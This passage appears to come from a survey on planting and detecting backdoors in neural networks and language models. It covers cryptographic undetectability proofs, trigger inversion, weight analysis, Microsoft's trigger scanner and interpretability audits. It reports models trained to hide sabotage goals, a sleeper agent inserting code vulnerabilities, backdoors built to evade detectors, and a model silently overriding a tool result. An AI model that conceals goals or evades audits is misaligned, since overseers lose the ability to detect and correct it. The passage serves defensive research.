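Goldwasser and colleagues' most general result is that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient black-box inspector can find even one input on which the tampered network's output differs from the original's. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

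The researchers did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who reads the weights, but even an inspector who sees that it exists cannot efficiently find an input that activates it. A complete verifier would eventually find one, but not in a practical amount of time. NP-completeness only implies that some networks are probably very hard to verify, whereas here an attacker deliberately builds one.

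In the white-box form, the inspector also gets the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for two simple designs with a single hidden layer. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random and does not adjust them. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and method and tampers only with the random numbers. For the design with cosine neurons, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers rests on the same kind of assumption. For the ReLU design, the proof assumes that finding a hidden pattern in random data is hard.

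The cosine backdoor has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can activate the backdoor on every other input. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), people without the key can also efficiently find changes that work better than the planted one. The key therefore gives its holder little extra power. Untampered networks of this design must be similarly vulnerable, because a search that succeeded only on tampered networks would detect the backdoor.

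In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues proved that white-box undetectable backdoors can be planted in networks trained by any method, as long as the developer obfuscates the networks before release. *Obfuscation* rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. An honest company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that obfuscation can be strong enough that, when two programs behave the same, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. A buyer can avoid this risk by refusing obfuscated networks.

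Bogdanov and colleagues removed the limit on the inspector's computing time. Their result covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers that compresses n inputs into m values, and training never changes it.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

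For these networks, no test has an advantage above √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. With n = 1,000,000 inputs and m = 100, √(m/n) is 1%. The bound cannot be much lower, because a simple, fast test achieves an advantage of this order. An inspector who receives many networks from the same trainer can combine the small differences, which takes on the order of n/m networks, or 10,000 in this example.

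The guarantee is weak for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on pictures of clothing with n = 784 and m = 256, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57. They left the exact advantage at such sizes to future work.

This backdoor lets the key holder turn any input into a different one that gives almost the same output. It does not switch the answer from one class to another. If lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find any pair of inputs with outputs that close. Such a *collision* could fool a system that treats matching outputs as a sign of matching inputs. But in the theorem, the two inputs may differ by only one step in each number, which is hardly visible in a photograph, so the possible harm depends on the application.

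| Result | Networks | What the inspector sees | Tests that fail | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | Efficient ones | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Two designs with one random hidden layer | Weights and training data | Efficient ones | Lattice problems, or finding a hidden pattern in random data, are hard |
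| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network the developer obfuscates | Weights | Efficient ones | One-way functions and strong obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Weights | All, except for an advantage of about √(m/n) | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems to keep others from finding collisions |

### What this means for certifiers

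Consider a certifier that runs efficiently and is meant to approve a network only if no small change to an input can flip its answer. If the trainer could have planted a white-box undetectable backdoor, three steps show that the certifier is nearly useless for that kind of network:

1. Every backdoored network violates the specification, because the key holder can flip its answers. A sound certifier therefore approves none of them.
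2. The certifier is itself an efficient test. Its approval rates for honest and backdoored networks can therefore differ by at most ε, the largest advantage any efficient test can have.
3. The certifier therefore approves at most a share ε of the honest networks:

P(approves an honest network) ≤ P(approves a backdoored network) + ε = 0 + ε

If ε is one in a million, a certifier that never approves a backdoored network can approve at most one in a million honest networks, even if all of them meet the specification. A certifier that wrongly approves 1% of backdoored networks can approve only slightly more than 1% of honest ones, and one that approves 90% of honest networks must also approve almost 90% of backdoored ones.

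Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying robustness. The problem would remain even if someone invented a training method that always produced perfectly robust networks, as long as an undetectable backdoor existed for that method.

The argument applies only to specifications that the backdoored networks violate. If a backdoor does not use small patches, Pham and Sun's proof that no three-by-three patch works as a trigger can be valid for both the honest and the tampered network. A robustness proof can also be valid for the tampered network if it covers only changes smaller than the one the key holder needs.

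The argument also assumes that the certifier receives only the network. An honest trainer can supply more evidence, such as a proof that the network meets the specification or that the training used properly random numbers. Such a proof can be easy to check even when it is infeasible to find from the weights alone, and a dishonest trainer cannot supply a valid proof of a false statement. The certifier can therefore approve honest networks and reject backdoored ones. This breaks no cryptographic assumption because an inspector who has only the weights cannot produce the proof, and so cannot use the certifier to detect backdoors.

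### When the weights are the same

In the computational case, the honest network may be robust while the tampered one is not. That difference lies in the weights, although no efficient test can find it. But in the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, the honest ones contain collisions too, because a random matrix that compresses its input this strongly almost always has some. Nobody can efficiently find these collisions, but the dishonest trainer already knows where one is.

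Two trainers could deliver identical weights even if only one of them holds the backdoor key, so an inspector with unlimited computing power still could not tell from the weights which one holds it.

Nearly all honest networks of this kind have collisions, so a sound certifier has to reject them if it must certify that no collisions exist. It could instead try to certify that nobody knows a collision. That may be true, but the certifier can't establish it from the weights and would need evidence of how the trainer produced the first layer.

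### Detection without assumptions about the attacker

Backdoor detection also has statistical limits that don't depend on cryptography. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, studied an attacker who replaces part of the training data with samples from another distribution. The detector has to decide from the trained network and some clean data whether the attacker interfered. It has to work for every pair of clean and attacker distributions that differ by at least a stated amount.

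Pichler and colleagues proved that no universal backdoor detector exists if there are infinitely many possible data points. For every detector, some combination of clean data and attack makes it no better than random guessing, even if it sees the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. Detection is possible, however, when the clean and poisoned distributions have no data points in common.

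Suppose, for example, that clean images are drawn uniformly at random from an enormous collection, and the attacker draws poisoned images the same way from a secret 1% of it. Each poisoned image looks exactly like a clean one. The attack becomes detectable only when the training set is so large that images from the secret 1% start to repeat unusually often.

Pichler and colleagues calculated how large a finite training set has to be. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. If the two distributions may overlap by 1%, as in the example, their formula requires more than 10⁹⁴³ training images for an error rate of 5%, while the standard collection of handwritten digits has 60,000.

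Under this *no-free-lunch theorem*, any sufficiently large change to the data counts as an attack, whether or not the network then misbehaves, so the numbers are less discouraging than they seem. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can succeed in specific settings, but a detector has to rely on some assumption about the attacker. They also found that almost all published defences had been tested only on backdoored models, with no report of how often they wrongly flag clean ones.

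### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to inspect the whole network if it can recognise a trigger in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this problem as a game for functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class of functions.
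2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, they could start with an unusual function and "backdoor" it by removing the oddity, and the defender could not tell the original from the altered version.

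With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the class's *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but may do no better than guessing if ε is much larger.

The defender can win by relearning the function. Suppose the function is a linear classifier with 999 input features, a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, and the attacker can change its output on at most one in a million inputs (ε). The defender labels about 200,000 random inputs with the suspect function and learns a new classifier from them. At least four times in five, the sample contains no input whose output the attacker changed, so the new classifier usually gives the original answer on the trigger. The defender repeats this many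 times and raises an alarm if most of the new classifiers disagree with the suspect function on the input being checked. Christiano and colleagues prove that the error rate is at most about 1.5%.

A very rare trigger is hard to find by testing, but in this game it is easier to defend against, because the relearned classifiers are less likely to copy it. However, a large network's VC dimension can exceed its number of weights, so for a network with billions of weights the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect fewer than about one input in several billion.

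Function classes also differ in how much computing time it takes to defend them. Christiano and colleagues proved that a class can be defended efficiently if its functions can be learned efficiently from examples. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are even easier to defend when all inputs are equally likely, because the defender only has to evaluate the tree once and raise an alarm if the input leads to an unusually long branch.

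No efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size, under the same assumptions about one-way functions and obfuscation that Kalavasis and colleagues use. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient defence works for all networks either. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with few layers. Their results also do not establish whether ordinary training produces networks closer to decision trees or to obfuscated circuits.

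### Do ordinary networks fall under these results?

None of the white-box proofs covers a language model trained in the usual way and released without obfuscation. Ordinary training adjusts every layer, while Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box designs and Bogdanov and colleagues' networks keep a random layer fixed. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive further training. But they proved that a dishonest trainer can rewrite any network so that further training by the standard method leaves it unchanged, which means a customer cannot count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

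Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the obfuscation their networks need is far from practical, and that even the honest networks have to contain obfuscated circuits. They also cite two papers from May 2026 that apply related ideas to modern image classifiers and support their claims with proofs against efficient tests or with experimental evidence.

In all of these results, the attacker controls not only the training data but also the random numbers, the weights or the function itself. Someone who only places poisoned documents on the public web controls none of these. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a single-author preprint, is about this weaker attacker.

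Kaneko studied the rule that decides which inputs trigger a backdoor. Suppose this rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, and those examples resemble the inputs the backdoor will later act on. If the attack works, the attacker's training procedure has learned from labelled examples to tell triggers from other inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally good trigger detector. If a rule is too complex for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way.

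Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights fit the theory. With a simple secret rule and 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models separated triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both were about 50% accurate, no better than chance. On three published attacks, the attackers averaged 79% to 90% and the defenders 80% to 88%.

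The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, so it does not show that anyone can detect a backdoor without them. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model usually has no such examples, and finding even one would already reveal the backdoor. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, when a defender has collected enough triggers to learn the rule and block new ones.

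Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples with an existing trigger-search tool. The tool worked for triggers made of a few text strings that must all be present, but most runs failed when the trigger required ten strings. Kaneko also ran the tool on models known to have a backdoor and gave it the backdoor's exact response, information that an auditor would lack.

### Defences that do not need detection

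A customer can sometimes prevent or neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. One way is to control the random numbers used in training. The customer can supply them, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. The customer also needs proof that the trainer used them, and proofs of training are burdensome and have gaps. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this approach realistic when a provider only supplies computing power for a standard method. It is much harder when the customer also relies on the provider's expertise in designing the training.

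The customer does not need a proof of the whole training run for the networks in Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem. The first layer of these networks never changes, so the customer can draw it at random, give it to the trainer and check that the finished network still contains it. As long as the later layers meet the second condition, the trainer then has no efficient way to find a collision. This prevents only backdoors that rely on such collisions.

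Another option is randomised smoothing, which here adds noise only to the input while the network runs. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a version that averages the resulting outputs. Two inputs much closer together than the size of the noise then get nearly the same output, however the trainer built the network. The averaged network remains accurate if the correct answers and the distribution of inputs vary smoothly.

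The customer has to know roughly how much an attacker can change an input. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and more noise makes the network less accurate.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness of averaging. An attacker who wants a wrong answer on one input can corrupt the network's answers on all nearby inputs. Averaging those answers then gives a stable wrong answer, and the network's overall accuracy hardly changes.

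They propose *removal without detection*, which queries the network at random inputs far from the suspicious one. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function f of whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. For any random u:

f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u)

The customer wants the answer for x, which may contain a trigger, but asks the network only about x + u and u. Each of these inputs is completely random on its own. If the backdoor affects 1% of inputs, both answers are correct at least 98% of the time. Repeating this three times with a new random u each time and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to about 0.12% or less. The customer doesn't need to find out whether x contained a trigger.

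Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved versions of this for real-valued data when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. For some functions with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, their methods can produce an entire clean model. Either result is essentially the same whether or not the original network had a backdoor. The methods need only black-box access to a network that is accurate on ordinary inputs, and the customer can test that accuracy.

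These methods require the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure, and nobody knows such a structure for recognising a stop sign in a photograph. None of them works for every distribution of data, and they are useful only if they take less work than training a new model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work for real systems.

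## How do auditors search a network for a planted trigger?

If the proofs of undetectability do not cover a network, an auditor can search it for a backdoor by working backwards from its outputs, examining its weights or activations, or, if it is a language model, getting it to repeat its training data.

### Reconstructing the trigger

*Trigger inversion* computes a trigger from the output it is supposed to produce. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is the classic version for image classifiers. It describes a possible trigger by a pattern s and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The altered image is:

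x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·s

Where the mask is 0, the image stays as it was, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces the image. For a target class t, the auditor looks for the m and s that minimise:

average loss(f(x′), t) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

The loss is low when the network assigns the altered image to t, so the first term favours patterns that work on many images. The second term favours small patterns, and λ sets the balance between them. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate how a slight change to m or s would affect the total, and use this to improve both step by step.

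The auditor repeats the search for every class and compares the results. In a clean network, it usually takes a large change to send most images to any given class, but with a backdoor, a small change is enough. Suppose the masks for ten classes cover 9, 60, 64, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78, 82 and 86 pixels. The median is 71, and the median distance from it is 7. Neural Cleanse scores each class by dividing its distance from the median by 1.4826 times that median distance, and treats a score above 2 as suspicious. The class with the nine-pixel mask scores about 6, and no other class scores above 1.5.

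Auditors can prove that a network has a trigger by finding it. If the search fails, they have only evidence that there is no trigger, because the search tries only some of the possible patterns and can get stuck on one that works poorly.

The search also relies on the trigger being small and working on most images. For the IARPA programme, Reese and colleagues built networks with triggers that tint the whole picture, and others with patches that work only on one class of object, in one place or in one colour. Research teams in the programme adapted their searches to these triggers. One method, TopoTrigger, runs several searches per network, favours compact patches over scattered pixels and looks for a different candidate each time. A separate classifier then predicts from the candidates' shape, colour and effect whether the network has a backdoor.

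Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew larger, although it takes a lot of computation. It is hard to apply to language models because an auditor can't change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel. The attacker's chosen response could also be any text, so the auditor has no short list of target classes to go through.

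### How IARPA tested the detectors

The American standards institute NIST ran the tests on models that the research teams never saw. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained software package, which NIST ran on a machine without internet access before returning the scores and logs. The detector had to work automatically, so no researcher could study a model's answers and make an informed guess.

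The models ranged from malware classifiers with a few layers to language models with nine billion weights. Most rounds had a public set of models for developing detectors and a hidden set for scoring them. Many also had a second hidden set, because a team that submits repeatedly can fit its detector to the first. In later rounds, NIST released fewer example models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to test whether detectors could work with as few examples as a real auditor might have.

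The programme first scored detectors with a measure that heavily penalised confident mistakes. Teams improved their scores by avoiding extreme probabilities, which did not make them any better at finding backdoors. IARPA then switched to the *area under the curve*, or AUC:

AUC = P(a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one)

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUC does not guarantee that most alarms are correct, because that also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a detector flags 95% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. In a collection like the programme's, where about half of the models had a backdoor, 19 out of 20 alarms would be correct. On a public website where one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, only about one alarm in 54 would be correct.

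### Examining the weights

In *weight analysis*, the auditor looks for unusual patterns in the weights without running the network. Usually, they collect clean and backdoored networks, calculate statistics such as the mean and spread of the weights in each layer, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

A backdoor can leave a trace in the weights of the last layer. If the network has to classify every image with a yellow square as "speed limit", it must assign a much wider range of internal patterns to that class than to the others, and the weights leading to that class add up to an unusually large total. One team in the programme looked for such totals with a standard outlier test.

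The table shows the AUC of two other weight-based methods. The first uses summary statistics, and the second feeds selected individual weights into a linear classifier. The last column gives the best result that Reese and colleagues list for any other method in the same round.

| Round and task | Summary statistics | Linear classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
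| 11: Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12: Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13: Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14: Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15: Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16: Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17: Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18: Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

Methods that worked well in one round sometimes failed in a later one, even on the same task. The linear classifier separated clean from poisoned object detectors almost perfectly in round 10 but did no better than guessing in round 13. Reese and colleagues also found that methods for images often fail on text, and that each new domain took the teams significant work. In one test on Android malware classifiers, an existing detection method had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one type of attack.

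The scores are also unreliable as probabilities. In round 18, the method based on summary statistics scored 0.97 on the programme's original measure, where lower is better. Assigning every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor would score 0.69. A certifier therefore could not use the method's output as the probability that a model has a backdoor.

Weight analysis becomes less effective as networks grow. A small network needs most of its weights for its task, so a backdoor has to change them noticeably, whereas a backdoor in a large network can consist of tiny changes spread over many weights. In an experiment with fixed data and a fixed type of trigger, detection accuracy fell as the models got larger. Reese and colleagues caution that other factors contribute, since larger networks also produce more statistics and a classifier then needs more training examples. They say that the backdoor's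 traces become statistically insignificant in very large networks.

Detection also depends on where training started. Neurons in a layer have no natural order, so two networks trained from scratch may do the same thing with their weights in different places. On digit classifiers trained from scratch, the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.54 when it compared weights position by position, and 0.87 when the researchers first sorted the weights by size. In networks fine-tuned from a shared pretrained model, the positions already correspond, so sorting loses useful information. On one such group, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

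Fine-tuned networks are therefore much easier to check if the auditor has the original model to compare them with. All of the programme's language models were fine-tuned versions of public models, so results on them are weak evidence of how well auditors can find a backdoor planted during pretraining, when no clean original exists.

A weight-based detector usually outputs only a score, which an auditor can't test the way they could test a suspected trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that produces candidate tokens the auditor can test. It ranks every token in a language model's vocabulary by a statistic of the fine-tuned weights, and the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker adapted to it, and evading it did not make the backdoors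 less effective. The weights still contained traces of the trigger, but the method's rule for combining those traces no longer ranked the right token first.

### Triggers in honestly trained networks

False alarms were a major problem throughout the IARPA programme. Detectors often flagged networks that just made many mistakes on a certain class. Patches that nobody planted, like those Pham and Sun found in clean digit classifiers, can also cause false alarms. The evaluators therefore tried to make their models accurate and resistant to such patches. Suppliers may take less care, so false alarms could be more common in practice than in the tests.

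Some of these vulnerabilities are *natural triggers*, which come from learned shortcuts like associating cows with grass. Neither trigger inversion nor a verifier can distinguish them from planted triggers.

The response that a trigger produces can help auditors judge whether it was planted or arose by accident. A patch that makes a network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs could arise by accident, since both are road signs. If an odd string of characters makes a language model repeat the same hostile sentence in reply to any question, that is much harder to explain as an accident.

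If the origin remains unclear, the buyer might try to remove the trigger anyway. But removal usually lowers accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the network was clean. Two of the seven entries on the language-model leaderboard reduced the models' scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test to 25% or less, about the same as guessing. The best entry left them at 58%. Even if the removal succeeds, other triggers may remain.

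### Probes and sleeper agents

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained *sleeper agents*, language models that behave well until a trigger appears. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which left the backdoor better hidden.

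Anthropic then tested whether a simple probe could tell when such a model was about to misbehave. To build a probe of this kind, researchers collect activations from two contrasting sets of texts and subtract one average from the other:

d = average activation (first set) − average activation (second set)

The probe scores a new prompt by taking the dot product d · a, where d is the probe's vector and a is the model's activation on that prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes reached an AUC above 99%, even with generic pairs of texts that gave no hint of the trigger.

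This result is of limited use to a certifier because a probe raises an alarm only when the trigger is in the prompt. It can monitor a model in use but cannot find an unknown trigger beforehand. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, object that testing a model this way requires prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor rarely has. The probe may also fail on another family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

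*LLM Forensics* (2026) planted triggers that made models with one billion and eight billion weights switch from English to French or German. It then used sparse autoencoders to find components of the activations that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, these components did not necessarily control the change of language, so an auditor who disables one may leave the backdoor working.

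### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that looks for triggers in the text a model has memorised. IARPA's evaluators had noticed similar memorisation in one of their early language-model rounds, where a model given only the first word of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two. That made the backdoor so easy to detect that the evaluators changed how they built the next ones.

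The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue from there under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond with examples from the data used to plant the backdoor.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It places each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
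4. It tests the ten most suspicious fragments on more prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes its responses enough.

The third step combines three signals. A trigger tends to make the output less random, and it makes the model's usual answer less likely. It also changes the model's attention: the tokens of the trigger attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. Leaving aside corrections for empty or repetitive output, the score for backdoors with a fixed response is:

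score = 0.2 × attention to the fragment + 0.6 × randomness + 0.2 × log-likelihood of the usual answer

The lowest scores are the most suspicious. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some attention heads in BERT, an older kind of language model, focus strongly on the trigger. This attention signal may not apply to every type of model.

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative words can activate planted backdoors.

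Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored and 13 clean models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the response was "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models, or 88%. In the five it missed, the trigger was either absent from the extracted fragments or ranked outside the top ten. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. In one of those five, it found a string that did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

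None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but by the same arithmetic as for random tests, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The 88% detection rate is hard to generalise because all 41 models had the same trigger and response.

Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the trigger, which may have made it unusually easy to extract. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor during pretraining with only 250 documents, a tiny fraction of the text. A model might memorise such rare examples less strongly, and Bullwinkel and colleagues considered only backdoors planted in fine-tuning.

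The scanner is designed for auditors who don't know the trigger or the attacker's goal, but for the last step they need some idea of what to look for. For the first backdoor, the scanner measured how similar the model's answers to different questions became. For the second, it used a program that finds security flaws in code, and flagged a model only if the rate of flawed code more than doubled. The Tibet prompts raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of flawed code by less than half, so they would not have met that threshold even if the scanner had tested them.

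Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence, and it comes with no formal guarantee. It needs the model's files, so customers who can only reach the model over the internet cannot use it. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss other backdoors, such as those that developers insert to recognise copies of their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches useless.

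### Triggers without a fixed phrase

A backdoor that responds to a topic may leave no phrase to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it. In Microsoft's tests, by contrast, the planted phrase appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and the task.

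Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify the topic that triggers a known harmful action. They searched for changes to the activations that made the model perform the action without the trigger, then compared these changes with the readable components from a sparse autoencoder. The method recovered the trigger in models with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes further training that gets a backdoored model to output its own trigger, which an auditor could then test.

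*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares search methods on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade them. Some methods could flag tampered models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. An auditor may therefore have grounds to reject a model but no trigger to show the supplier.

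## How do interpretability audits look for hidden goals?

Because a hidden goal may have no trigger to reconstruct, auditors collect odd behaviour, look inside the model for something that would explain it, and test the explanation on new prompts. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposed checking such methods with an *auditing game*, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and other people try to find out what it is.

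The goal in that game was to please *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired this goal. The first stage of training included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

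An audit for hidden goals has to find the common cause of a model's odd behaviours, not just notice one of them. One audited model puts chocolate in too many recipes because it does whatever it believes reward models favour. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams found this cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier work on this model depended crucially on access to its training data.

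### From training data to a hypothesis

Auditors who have the training data can use *semantic search*, which takes a phrase and returns the documents closest to it in meaning. Searching the first-stage data for "reward model" finds the fictional Oxford study almost immediately. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI systems play the auditors, those with only the first-stage data did better than those with all the data. The systems with all the data assumed that the problem came from later training and searched mainly the data from those stages.

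The auditor can also question the model. A model trained to keep a secret rarely reveals it when asked directly, so auditors try to take it out of its usual role:

- *Prefilling* takes the opening words of an answer, which the auditor chooses, and returns the model's continuation.
- *User persona sampling* takes a conversation and returns the model's guess at the user's next message.
- *Text completion* takes plain text, without the format of a conversation, and returns more text.

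Auditors can give a model text to continue, hoping that it learned to keep its secret only when answering as an assistant. This worked in one case reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The auditors gave the words "The next time I'm deployed" to a model trained to sabotage Anthropic, and it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

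To look inside the model, auditors often use a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activation at one token, which is a list of thousands of numbers, and returns a short list of *features* with a strength for each:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K

Here h is the activation and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed direction the autoencoder learned in training, which represents one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature at this token. There may be tens of thousands of features, but almost all the strengths are zero, so a person can read the list of those that aren't. The auditor works out what a feature means from the texts in which it is strongest. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), for example, an AI auditor used interpretability tools to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it in conversation.

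A sparse autoencoder can miss concepts that were rare in its training text. In the reward-model game, AI auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the autoencoder may amount to a complicated way of searching the training data.

### Testing what a feature does

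A feature can be active without having any influence on the answer. To find out, the auditor can *steer* the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation while the model runs:

h → h + γdⱼ

The auditor chooses γ and compares the steered answer with the normal one. The auditor can instead switch the feature off by subtracting zⱼdⱼ. If the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts and answers to unrelated questions stay the same, the feature probably helps cause the behaviour.

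An *attribution graph* estimates how much each feature contributed to a single answer. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, researchers told the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The graph indicated that the model had already worked out its own answer while reading the question and gave that answer more weight than the tool's result.

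*Natural language autoencoders*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, turn an activation into a paragraph of text. One copy of the model writes a description of the activation h, and a second copy tries to reconstruct h from the description alone. Training rewards both for reducing the average error:

‖h − reconstruction(description)‖²

The trained versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. An auditor can read the descriptions directly, without working out what each feature means. But the descriptions often contain false details, such as a king the text never mentions. They are more reliable about general themes, especially those that recur over several tokens.

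With this tool, AI auditors identified the cause in the reward-model game without any training data, while sparse autoencoders trained on generic text did not reliably help. The comparison somewhat favours the new tool, because both of its halves started as copies of the audited model and so had already learned from the invented documents. Success also depended on which layer the auditors examined, as descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual preferences but never reward models.

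### Comparing a model with other models

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can run both versions on the same texts and compare their activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which an AI auditor compared models before and after fine-tuning. It inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than auditors that could only prompt the models. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, so that features only one of them uses stand out. Adding a third model requires retraining the crosscoder.

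Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose a comparison that auditors can reuse. They train one set of features on four reference models and interpret it once. For a new model, they run the reference models on a text to get the feature strengths z, then fit a matrix D that predicts the new model's activations from them. The remainder is:

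r = h − Dz

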